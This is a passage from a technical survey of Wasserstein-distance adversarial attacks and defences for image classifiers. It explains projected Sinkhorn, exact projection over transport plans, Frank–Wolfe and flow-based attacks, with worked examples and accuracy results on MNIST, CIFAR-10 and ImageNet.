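A limit on displacement, as in the warping attacks, treats black and white pixels alike. The Wasserstein distance instead treats an image as mass spread over the pixels, with the most on white pixels and none on black ones, and measures a change by the amount of mass moved times the distance it travels. Images within a given Wasserstein distance of the original form a convex set, but projecting onto that set is much harder than projecting onto a norm ball.

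### Cost matrix, coupling and distance

Divide the $n$ pixel values of an image by their total, so that they sum to 1, and call the result $x$. Let $z$ be a changed image, also with a total of 1. The cost matrix $C$ gives the cost $C_{ij}$ of moving one unit of mass from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, usually the distance between them in pixel widths. A coupling $\Pi$, or transport plan, is a table whose entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the mass that goes from $i$ to $j$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest coupling that turns $x$ into $z$:

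$$d(x,z)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\mathbf 1=x,\quad \Pi^{\top}\mathbf 1=z .$$

The two constraints say that row $i$ sums to the mass that pixel $i$ starts with and column $j$ to the mass that pixel $j$ ends with. For a row of three pixels that changes from $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$, the cheapest coupling is:

| | To pixel 1 | To pixel 2 | To pixel 3 | Sum |
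|---|---|---|---|---|
| From pixel 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| From pixel 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| From pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |

One tenth of the mass moves by one pixel, so the distance is 0.1.

This distance can rank two changes in the opposite order from $\ell_\infty$. Take a row of three white pixels followed by three black ones, and compare shifting the picture one pixel to the right with turning every pixel mid-grey:

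| Changed row | $\ell_\infty$ size | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The shift turns one white pixel black, the largest $\ell_\infty$ change possible, but no mass has to move more than one pixel. Greying the row moves half the mass three pixels. In a row of 28 pixels, the shift would still measure 1 and the greying 7.

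### Projecting with an entropy term

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter built the first attack under this budget, a version of PGD, in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. Each iteration takes a sign step on the pixel values to get an image $w$, then looks for the image $z$ nearest to $w$ in Euclidean distance among those within Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the original.

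That projection requires finding a coupling as well as an image, and for MNIST the coupling has more than 600,000 entries. Even computing one Wasserstein distance means solving a linear program. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) notes that general solvers take time that grows at least as fast as $d^3\log d$ for $d$ pixels, and can take seconds for a few hundred pixels.

Cuturi's faster method is entropic regularisation. It adds $\frac1\lambda\sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$ to the transport cost, which favours couplings that spread the mass over many entries. The best coupling then has the form

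$$\Pi_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}\,v_j .$$

Only the factors $u_i$ and $v_j$ are unknown. The Sinkhorn updates find them by rescaling the rows to their required sums, then the columns to theirs, and repeating until both sets of sums match. Each update needs little more than a matrix–vector product, which graphics processors compute quickly.

Spreading the mass moves some of it unnecessarily, though. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each hold half the mass and the image doesn't change. The exact coupling leaves all the mass in place, so the transport cost is 0. With $\lambda=2$, the regularised coupling moves 12% of the mass between the pixels, at a cost of 0.12. With $\lambda=9$, the cost is about 0.0001.

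Wong and colleagues added the same entropy term to the projection:

$$\min_{z,\,\Pi\ge0}\ \tfrac12\lVert w-z\rVert_2^2+\tfrac1\lambda\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\mathbf 1=x,\quad \Pi^\top\mathbf 1=z,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\epsilon .$$

The constraints are the exact ones, so the solution really is within the budget. It just isn't the nearest such image to $w$.

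Each constraint gets a dual variable, which acts as a price for violating it. There is one $\alpha_i$ for each source pixel, one $\beta_j$ for each destination, and a single $\psi\ge0$ for the transport budget. At the optimum,

$$\Pi_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j},\qquad z_j=w_j-\beta_j/\lambda .$$

The algorithm, called projected Sinkhorn, updates the three in turn:

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow \log x_i-\log\sum_j e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1+\beta_j},$$

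$$\beta_j\leftarrow \lambda w_j-\omega\Big(\lambda e^{\lambda w_j}\sum_i e^{\alpha_i-\psi C_{ij}-1}\Big),$$

$$\psi\leftarrow \psi+t\,\frac{\sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}-\epsilon}{\sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $\omega(s)$ is the Lambert function, the number $a$ for which $ae^a=s$, and $t$ is a step length small enough to keep $\psi$ from going negative. The $\alpha$ update makes the coupling's rows sum to the original image, and the $\beta$ update makes its columns sum to the current $z$. The last update raises $\psi$, the penalty on distance, when the total mass-weighted distance in the coupling is more than $\epsilon$ and lowers it when the total is less.

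### Moving mass only to nearby pixels

Each round of updates still takes time proportional to $n^2$. Wong and colleagues therefore let mass move only within a $k\times k$ window around its starting pixel, and only within its own colour channel. This reduces the time per round to order $nk^2$, which is linear in the number of pixels. With a $5\times 5$ window, each CIFAR-10 pixel has 25 possible destinations instead of 1,024.

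The 5-by-5 window restricts the problem, because no mass can move more than two pixels in either direction. In tests on MNIST, 5-by-5 and 7-by-7 windows gave similar results. A 3-by-3 window was too small, and an attack using it on a network certified against $\ell_\infty$ changes could not reduce the network's accuracy below 41%, even at a radius of 1.83.

On CIFAR-10, the projection usually converged in 30 to 40 rounds, each taking about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images. At that rate, the projections in a 400-step attack would take four to five minutes per batch, and a count of queries would not include this time.

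### The 2019 results

Wong and colleagues started each attack with a small radius and enlarged it every ten steps until the label changed. On an ordinary MNIST network, the attack succeeded on 50% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 94% at a radius of 1. Rounding each pixel to black or white, which can defeat $\ell_\infty$ attacks on MNIST, protected only marginally against this attack.

These were the CIFAR-10 accuracies at a radius of 0.1, which allows a tenth of the mass to move by one pixel:

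| Network | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 3% |
| Smaller network certified against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 2/255 | 66% | 61% |
| Trained on the attack's own examples | 80.7% | 76% |

Wong and colleagues could not extend existing certified defences to this budget. Many of those defences track the range of values each pixel can take, and moving the mass of a single pixel uses very little of the budget, so any one pixel can become fully dark or much brighter. Later that year, Levine and Feizi avoided this problem in *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) by describing a change as flows between neighbouring pixels. The total flow is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance (where the distance between pixels is the number of horizontal plus vertical steps), so they could add random noise to the flows and reuse certificates designed for $\ell_1$.

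### What was wrong with the budget and the attack

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found a loophole in the definition, which ignores overall brightness because it normalises images before comparing them. Dividing every pixel by 30 therefore gives a distance of zero, yet it made the adversarially trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test set. The 2019 attack did not use this loophole, because it rescaled its results to the original total. Hu and colleagues made keeping that total an explicit rule, so their allowed set contains only images with the same total mass as the original, every pixel in $[0,1]$, and a Wasserstein distance of at most $\epsilon$ from the original.

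They also found that the 2019 attack often used less than half its budget. The entropy term is at least partly responsible, since it causes pointless exchanges between pixels that count towards the cost of the coupling. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, measured the shortfall on two random 400-pixel images 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give a distance of exactly 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn gave between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm moved it to a distance between 0.36 and 0.56.

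Reducing the entropy weight helps only up to a point, because the calculation eventually breaks down numerically. An exact projection, which Wu and colleagues also developed, makes the attack much stronger.

A large entropy term also seems to explain why the perturbations followed the shapes in the picture, which Wong and colleagues had attributed to the Wasserstein distance. Wu and colleagues' attacks reproduced the shapes when the entropy term was large, but moved only a few pixels when it was small or absent.

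Clipping was a more serious fault because it could push images over budget. Suppose a pixel at 0.9 receives 0.3 from its neighbour. Clipping it to 1 removes 0.2 from the image. When the distance calculation renormalises the image, it in effect spreads that 0.2 over every bright pixel, so mass that moved one pixel counts as having moved much farther. The 2019 attack rarely exceeded its budget this way because it left part of that budget unused. But when Hu and colleagues combined stronger attacks with the original projection and clipping, the images were over budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%.

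### The constrained projection and a better step

Hu and colleagues moved the brightness limit into the projection by adding the constraint $z_j\le r$, where $r$ is full brightness divided by the image's total mass. Each pixel gets another dual variable, $\phi_j$, and the solution becomes

$$z_j=w_j-\frac{\beta_j+\phi_j}{\lambda},\qquad \phi_j=\max\big(0,\ \lambda(w_j-r)-\beta_j\big).$$

If a pixel would end up above $r$, $\phi_j$ is just large enough to bring it down to $r$. Otherwise, $\phi_j$ is zero and the formula is unchanged. The other updates account for $\phi$, so the excess mass moves elsewhere within the budget. The projection stops only when the coupling is at most 1% over budget and the total mass is within 1% of its correct value.

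The extra constraint more than doubled the running time, but starting each projection from the previous step's dual variables recovered most of that. Hu and colleagues attacked the whole MNIST test set on an ordinary network and recorded the average radius at which the label changed:

| Attack | Running time | Average radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 attack | 34 minutes | 0.443 |
| Constrained projection | 78 minutes | 0.460 |
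| Constrained projection, reusing dual variables | 38 minutes | 0.460 |
| The same with a new gradient step | 38 minutes | 0.135 |

The corrected projection made the attack slightly weaker, as expected from a smaller allowed set. The last two rows use the same allowed set and projection, so the drop from 0.460 to 0.135 comes entirely from better search.

The new step can change a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass, far more than the old one could, and it follows the gradient itself instead of the gradient's sign. The sign works poorly when total mass is fixed because it ignores the sizes of the slopes. If two neighbouring pixels have slopes of 3 and 1, moving mass from the second to the first raises the loss, but a sign step brightens both by the same amount, which doesn't cause the projection to move mass between them.

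Hu and colleagues tested the two changes on the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. The columns give the radius multiplied by the number of pixels, so 100 is a radius of about 0.13 on MNIST. The entries are accuracies in per cent:

| Network and attack | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 2019 attack | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 | 83 | 71 |
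| MNIST: larger step | 96 | 94 | 88 | 69 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST: larger step along the gradient | 90 | 68 | 39 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: 2019 attack | 82 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 80 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10: larger step | 80 | 70 | 55 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10: larger step along the gradient | 68 | 35 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The small-radius figures are slightly above the networks' accuracy on the full test sets, so they probably come from a sample. Hu and colleagues also define the distance for a colour image as a sum over its three channels, so their CIFAR-10 radii may not match those used in 2019. Even so, most of the robustness that adversarial training seemed to restore was due to the attack failing.

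Training on the stronger attack worked better. At a budget of 100 on the same scale, the new networks kept 81% accuracy on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39% and 20% for the old ones. The CIFAR-10 result needs some caution, because accuracy fell to 43% at 200 and stayed there at 400, 800 and 1,600. Attack success that stops rising as the budget grows is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed, and it suggests that the attack was getting stuck.

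The new networks mostly didn't cope better with everyday changes such as small shifts, even though that was the original motivation for this budget. After a translation by 10% of the image's width, the robust CIFAR-10 network was right on 84.0% of images and an ordinary one on 94.5%. The robust network did much better on blurred images, with 69.5% against 35.1% at the mildest blur. The radii partly explain the poor result on shifts. Hu and colleagues measured a Wasserstein distance of about 1 for a translation of only 5%, which is small compared with the distance for greying the picture but still ten times a budget of 0.1.

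### Letting the total mass change

Ordinary transport requires both images to have the same total mass, since otherwise no coupling can satisfy the row and column sums. Unbalanced transport penalizes violations of these sums instead of forbidding them, so mass can appear or disappear. *Scaling Algorithms for Unbalanced Optimal Transport Problems* (Chizat, Peyré and colleagues, 2016) gave Sinkhorn-like algorithms for it.

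Subramanyam, in *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, an undated manuscript whose latest references are from 2021, turned this into an attack. It measures the change from $x$ to $z$ by

$$\min_{\Pi\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}+\eta\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\mathbf 1\,\|\,x)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi^\top\mathbf 1\,\|\,z),$$

where

$$\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_i \big(a_i\log(a_i/b_i)-a_i+b_i\big)$$

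is zero when $a$ and $b$ agree and positive otherwise. A further term, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert z-w\rVert_2^2$, keeps $z$ close to the image after the gradient step. The updates still rescale rows and columns in turn, but with less force:

$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\frac{\tau}{\tau+\eta}\Big(\alpha_i+\eta\log\frac{x_i}{r_i}\Big),$$

where $r_i$ is the current sum of row $i$. If $\tau$ were infinite, the fraction would be 1 and this would be an ordinary Sinkhorn update. At Subramanyam's settings of $\tau=0.01$ and $\eta=0.001$, it is 10/11.

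The attack needs no normalisation and is fast. With ten gradient steps and ten rounds of updates, it took 3.2 minutes to break the MNIST test set, compared with 43 minutes for the attack of Hu and colleagues. These were the accuracies before and after it:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.9% → 1.7% | 94.8% → 0.0% |
| Trained by Wong and colleagues | 97.3% → 0.0% | 81.7% → 0.7% |
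| Trained by Hu and colleagues | 92.8% → 4.7% | 84.4% → 0.0% |

Part of that strength must come from how little the attacker is restricted. Under the penalties above, erasing one unit of mass and creating it elsewhere adds a penalty of $\tau$ for each step, or 0.02 in total. If the cost matrix measures distance in pixel widths, as its formula suggests, moving the same unit by one pixel adds a penalty of 1. In that case, the attacker can change pixel values with almost no penalty by erasing and creating mass instead of moving it.

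The attack's budget is also looser. Its limit of 0.2 on the transport cost is only a stopping condition, alongside a limit of ten rounds, and the transport cost doesn't include mass that appears or disappears. Subramanyam says the attack's distances are not comparable with those of the two earlier attacks. The shorter running time and lower accuracies are therefore not evidence that the attack searches better.

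## Optimising the transport plan instead of the image

Projected Sinkhorn updates the pixel values, then finds a transport plan that brings the image back within the budget. In 2020 Wu and colleagues eliminated the image as a variable and optimised the transport plan directly. The best attack is the same, but the projection is simple enough to compute exactly at every step.

### Eliminating the image

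With the image scaled to a total mass of 1, as before, the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_z\; L(z,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,z)\le\epsilon .$$

An image $z$ is within the budget exactly when some coupling $\Pi$ has row sums $x$, column sums $z$ and a cost of at most $\epsilon$. The column sums determine the image, so the attacker can write $\Pi^\top\mathbf 1$ wherever $z$ appears:

$$\max_{\Pi\ge0}\; L(\Pi^\top\mathbf 1,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\mathbf 1=x,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\epsilon .$$

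Every allowed coupling gives an image within the budget, and every image within the budget comes from at least one allowed coupling. The two problems are therefore equivalent, with the same best loss, if we ignore the upper limit on pixel values. A coupling can't make a pixel negative, but it can put more mass on a pixel than full brightness allows. Wu and colleagues drop the upper limit during the search and restore it at the end, so they search a relaxation of the attacker's actual problem.

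The gradient is simple. If $g_j$ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Pi_{ij}}=g_j .$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the coupling depends only on where the mass arrives, so every row of it equals the same vector $g$, which one ordinary backward pass computes. The row sums are fixed, so sending more mass from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ leaves less to send from $i$ elsewhere. Moving a unit of mass from $i$ to $j$ instead of leaving it at $i$ changes the loss by about $g_j-g_i$ and uses $C_{ij}$ of the budget.

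The new problem has far more variables, which is a bigger obstacle for memory than for the search. The map from coupling to image is linear, equivalent to adding one fixed linear layer in front of the network, so a loss that is concave in the pixels is also concave in the coupling. But a full coupling for an ImageNet photograph has about 23 billion entries, or 91 gigabytes in single precision. Wu and colleagues use the same 5-by-5 window as the 2019 attack, which leaves at most 25 destinations per pixel value and about 3.8 million entries in total.

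### Projecting row by row

A gradient step of length $\eta$ adds $\eta g$ to every row of the coupling and gives a table $G$ that usually breaks the constraints. The projection looks for the nearest allowed coupling:

$$\min_{\Pi\ge0}\;\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}(\Pi_{ij}-G_{ij})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\mathbf 1=x,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\epsilon .$$

Without the cost limit, each row could be solved separately by replacing its entries with the nearest non-negative numbers that sum to $x_i$. This is done by subtracting the same amount from every entry and setting negative results to zero. Sorting the row is enough to find that amount.

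The limit on total transport cost couples the rows through a single multiplier $\psi\ge0$. For a given $\psi$, the algorithm subtracts $\psi C_{ij}$ from each $G_{ij}$ and then projects each row separately. Increasing $\psi$ reduces movement and therefore the total transport cost. If the cost is at most $\epsilon$ when $\psi=0$, the projection is finished. Otherwise, bisection finds the $\psi$ at which the cost equals $\epsilon$.

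Take a row of three pixels with masses $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, a cost equal to the distance in pixels, a budget of 0.1 and a loss gradient of $(0, 1, 3)$. The attack starts from the coupling that leaves all mass in place and takes a step of length 0.1. The right price turns out to be 0.12:

| Row | After the gradient step | After subtracting the price | After the row projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pixel 1 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.50, −0.02, 0.06 | 0.47, 0, 0.03 |
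| From pixel 2 | 0, 0.40, 0.30 | −0.12, 0.40, 0.18 | 0, 0.26, 0.04 |
| From pixel 3 | 0, 0.10, 0.50 | −0.24, −0.02, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0.20 |

Moving 0.03 by two pixels and 0.04 by one has a transport cost of exactly 0.1. The column sums give the new image, $(0.47, 0.26, 0.27)$, which raises the linear approximation of the loss by 0.17.

Wu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier for the cost limit, which gives the bisection its starting interval. In their experiments the bound was usually between 2 and 3, so 15 halvings narrowed the interval to a width of about 0.0001. They recommend taking the coupling from the upper end of the final interval, because its transport cost never exceeds the limit. They had first tried Dykstra's algorithm, a standard method that alternates between the row constraints and the cost limit, but it converged very slowly in some cases.

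### A linear step and a tie

Their second attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which replaces the projection with a linear problem over the allowed set. The task is now to maximise $\sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}g_j$ under the same constraints. In the three-pixel example, the attacker can compare the possible moves by how much loss they add per unit of transport cost:

| Move | Rise in loss per unit of mass | Cost per unit of mass | Rise per unit of cost |
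|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pixel 1 to 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Pixel 2 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The best plan uses the whole budget on the last move, shifting 0.1 from pixel 2 to pixel 3. This gives the image $(0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$ and raises the linearised loss by 0.2. The projected step gained less because the projection also keeps the plan close to $G$. A longer gradient step would have brought the result closer to the best plan.

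For a full image, the attacker needs a faster method than a general linear-programming solver, and a price on transport again separates the rows. At price $\psi$, all the mass at pixel $i$ goes to the destination with the highest value of $g_j-\psi C_{ij}$. The best price in the example is 2, where the values are:

| | To pixel 1 | To pixel 2 | To pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pixel 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
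| From pixel 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| From pixel 3 | −4 | −1 | 3 |

Pixels 1 and 3 keep their mass. For pixel 2, staying and moving to pixel 3 tie at 1 when the multiplier is 2, so moving any amount from 0 to 0.3 is equally good, although only 0.1 solves the original problem. A small rounding error can also push the multiplier off 2. Just below 2, all 0.3 moves and the transport cost is three times the budget, while just above 2, nothing moves.

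The cost limit can break the tie because the best plan must use the whole budget. Wu and colleagues point out that this generally requires solving a system of equations over many tied entries, which runs poorly on graphics processors and is sensitive to rounding. A weighted average would also work here, since combining one third of the plan just below the critical price with two thirds of the plan just above it gives a plan that moves exactly 0.1.

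Wu and colleagues instead smooth the choice with an entropy term of weight $\gamma$, which gives each price exactly one plan:

$$\Pi_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{e^{(g_j-\psi C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{(g_k-\psi C_{ik})/\gamma}} .$$

With $\gamma=0.001$, the weight used on all three datasets, a Lagrange multiplier of 2.0007 moves one third of pixel 2's mass, the required 0.1. With $\gamma=1$, the same budget raises the linearised loss by only about 0.15, because some of the mass moves less usefully or even in the wrong direction. Since the effect of $\gamma$ depends on the scale of the gradient, the attack first divides the gradient by its largest entry.

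The attack then moves part of the way to this plan, as it does on norm balls. Here the fraction is $2/(t+1)$ at step $t$, a schedule that worked without the tuning that PGD's step length needs.

### Time per step

For $n$ pixel values and a $k\times k$ window, the work in one round of each inner solver grows as follows:

| Solver | Full coupling | Windowed coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | $n^2$ | $nk^2$ |
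| Exact projection | $n^2\log n$ | $nk^2\log k$ |
| Linear step with entropy | $n^2$ | $nk^2$ |

The logarithm comes from sorting the rows, which in theory makes the exact projection slower per round than projected Sinkhorn. But on a P100 graphics processor, the exact projection was five to seven times faster per round on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about twice as fast on ImageNet. The linear step was another two to three times faster. Projected Sinkhorn has to evaluate the Lambert function for every pixel, which took 26% to 32% of its time in a separate measurement. On a 2080 Ti, however, projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster per round than the exact projection on ImageNet.

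The new solvers also need fewer rounds, typically 15, compared with 80 to 116 for projected Sinkhorn on MNIST. Together, the two reductions make a complete projection on MNIST roughly 30 to 50 times faster. The whole attack speeds up by less, because each step still requires a forward and backward pass through the network.

### Tests of strength

In the synthetic projection test from the last section, PGD and Frank–Wolfe over couplings both gave the correct distances, 0.500 and 0.797. Projected Sinkhorn gave distances that were too small in both cases. Reducing its entropy weight narrowed the gap but raised the number of rounds from 28 to 205 at a radius of 0.5.

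In 2020 Wu and colleagues attacked the ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, and a ResNet-50 on the first 100 images of ImageNet's validation set. The accuracies below are percentages. Projected Sinkhorn uses the best entropy weight that ran without numerical failure. The last two columns show results before the attack brings pixel values back within their limits.

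| Dataset, radius | Projected Sinkhorn | Exact projection | Frank–Wolfe | Exact projection, no pixel limits | Frank–Wolfe, no pixel limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 | 42.6 | 48.3 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 82.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 58.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
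| ImageNet, 0.001 | 61 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 38 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A radius of 0.005 lets the attacker move 0.5% of the image's mass by one pixel. The 2019 attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 3% at a radius of 0.1, which is twenty times larger. With the 2019 attack's entropy weight, accuracy at 0.005 was still 85.7%.

Wu and colleagues ran projected Sinkhorn without the pixel limits in this comparison because they had no efficient way to enforce them for that attack. The fair comparison on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005 is therefore with their own attack run without the limits, which lowers accuracy to 0.2%, against 65.6% for projected Sinkhorn. With the limits, their attack lowers accuracy to 3.4%, so the fair comparison shows an even wider gap.

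Most of the gap arises because projected Sinkhorn leaves much of its budget unused. On 100 MNIST images with a radius of 0.5, its adversarial examples were on average only 0.11 away from the originals. The exact projection used 0.49 without the pixel limits and 0.44 with them. Frank–Wolfe used 0.43 and 0.40 respectively, which may partly explain why it was usually slightly weaker than the exact projection. Wu and colleagues suggest that Frank–Wolfe's entropy term and untuned step schedule may also contribute.

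### The variable and the projection

The new attack differs from the old one in that it searches over couplings and projects exactly. For Frank–Wolfe, searching over couplings instead of images makes almost no difference. The linear problem has the same best image whether the attacker states it over images or couplings, and averaging two couplings also averages their images. Apart from ties and the small entropy term, the method would visit the same images either way, and the coupling is only a tool for solving the linear problem.

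For PGD the choice of variable does matter, because the nearest coupling may not give the nearest image. In the three-pixel example, a step of length 0.1 on the pixel values followed by an exact projection of the image gives about $(0.467, 0.267, 0.267)$, not $(0.47, 0.26, 0.27)$. The difference is small here, and nothing suggests that it generally favours couplings.

The error in the old projection has a much clearer effect. With a step length of 0.01 or less, projected Sinkhorn barely lowered accuracy, because every projection pulled the image back towards the original, undoing the progress. It needed steps of 0.1 or 1, which made the loss fluctuate. With exact projection, a step length of 0.01 gave the highest loss. So most of the gain probably comes from the exact projection, and the main benefit of the coupling variable is to make that projection fast enough to use. The synthetic test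 shows that the image can also be projected exactly, but each projection there required a long run of PGD or Frank–Wolfe over couplings.

Wu and colleagues did not test an exact image projection against a network, so their experiments do not isolate the effect of optimising the transport plan instead of the image. Hu and colleagues provide a partial check, because they kept the pixel variable and the entropy term but took larger steps along the gradient. Their attack needed an average radius of 0.135 on an ordinary MNIST network. Interpolating between the accuracies that Wu and colleagues report gives about 0.13 for their exact projection with pixel limits. On this network, larger steps therefore recover nearly all the strength of the new attack.

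On the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues trained to resist Wasserstein attacks, Hu and colleagues' attack left 39% accuracy at a radius of about 0.13, while the exact projection left 1.1% at the smaller radius of 0.1. The two studies may have used different numbers of steps and different test images, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Restoring the pixel limits

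Without an upper limit on pixel brightness, the search often moves mass onto pixels that are already bright. In the MNIST test at a radius of 0.5, the exact-projection attack raised one pixel to 4.1 times full brightness, and in the worst image 16% of the mass was above the limit. Clipping would remove that mass, so the Wasserstein distance to the original would no longer be defined.

Wu and colleagues therefore project the finished coupling once more, with the extra constraint that no column may sum to more than full brightness. This adds a Lagrange multiplier for every destination pixel. The algorithm alternates between bisection on the transport multiplier and 10 to 20 gradient steps on the pixel multipliers. It takes a few hundred rounds to reach reasonable precision, which is too slow to repeat after every attack step.

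Enforcing the limit only at the end weakens the attack. In the table, MNIST accuracy at a radius of 0.1 rises from 42.6% to 63.4%. Some of this increase is unavoidable because the limit makes the allowed set smaller. The rest arises because the search ends before the limit is applied, so it cannot use the displaced mass elsewhere.

The gap is obvious for Frank–Wolfe on the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues trained:

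| Radius | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe, no pixel limits | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Frank–Wolfe, limits restored at the end | 4.8 | 21.6 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 39.6 |
| Exact projection, limits restored at the end | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Accuracy should never rise with the radius, since an attacker with a larger budget could reuse the examples found at radius 0.1 and keep accuracy to at most 4.8%. The final repair had to undo more when the relaxed search made better use of its extra budget. Hu and colleagues avoid this by including the limit in every projection, though their projection keeps the entropy term.

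### Training on the stronger attack

Wu and colleagues chose Frank–Wolfe for adversarial training because it is fast. They used 40 steps per image on MNIST with a radius of 0.3, and at most 30 steps on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.005. The table compares their networks with those Wong and colleagues trained on the 2019 attack. The last column gives each network's lowest accuracy across the projected Sinkhorn, exact projection and Frank–Wolfe attacks, with pixel limits for the two newer attacks.

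| Network | Trained on | No attack | Test radius | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2019 attack | 97.3% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| MNIST | Frank–Wolfe | 95.8% | 0.5 | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 attack | 81.7% | 0.005 | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frank–Wolfe | 82.6% | 0.005 | 56.8% |

Training on the weak attack made the MNIST network less robust. At a radius of 0.1, the attack with exact projection reduced its accuracy to 1.1%, compared with 63.4% for the ordinary network. The same kind of training helped on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network kept only 3.4% accuracy at a radius of 0.005.

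The 59.7% accuracy for the new MNIST network is probably too high. Accuracy was 44.6% without the pixel limits, so an attack that handled the limits throughout could bring it well below 59.7%. Training collapsed when Wu and colleagues tried radii of 0.4 and 0.5 on MNIST.

### Searching over flows between neighbours

A coupling records how much mass moves between every pair of pixels. If the distance between pixels is the number of horizontal plus vertical steps, the attacker only needs to record the net flow between neighbouring pixels, because any longer move is a chain of steps between neighbours. *Wasserstein Smoothing* proves that, with this pixel distance, the Wasserstein distance equals the smallest total absolute flow that turns one image into the other.

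An MNIST image has 1,512 borders between neighbouring pixels, whereas a full coupling has 614,656 entries and a coupling with a 5-by-5 window has up to 19,600. The flows are also not limited to a window, so they can carry mass any distance.

If $f_{ij}$ is the flow from pixel $i$ to its neighbour $j$, the slope of the loss with respect to $f_{ij}$ is $g_j-g_i$. In the three-pixel example, the slopes are 1 across the first border and 2 across the second. The best use of a total flow of 0.1 is to send it all across the second border, which gives the same plan as before. The budget is now an $\ell_1$ limit on the flows, and no pixel may end up with negative mass.

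Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, built an attack that optimises this variable for grey-scale images. It takes a gradient step on the flows, then uses a standard convex solver to find the nearest flows that satisfy the budget and keep every pixel non-negative. The projection does not limit how bright a pixel can become. With each attack limited to 30 iterations, their attack took about 1/160 as much time per image as the 2019 attack, but its perturbations were around 1.2 times larger.

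Wegel and colleagues describe these as first experiments and say that they have not evaluated the attack thoroughly. Part of the extra size might come from how distance was measured. A diagonal move has length 2 in horizontal and vertical steps but 1.41 in the straight-line distance of the 2019 attack, and they don't say which distance they used for the comparison. The 2019 attack is also a weak baseline, since the attack of Hu and colleagues needs less than a third of its radius on MNIST. A perturbation 1.2 times larger than the baseline's is therefore probably far from the smallest possible. The flow variable can describe every image within its budget, at least before pixel limits, so the shortfall comes from the search.

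In 2025 Le and colleagues also optimised a transport plan, but theirs sets how much probability moves from each image in a dataset to each of several attacked versions, rather than how much brightness moves from each pixel to its neighbours.

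## Sharing one transport budget across a dataset

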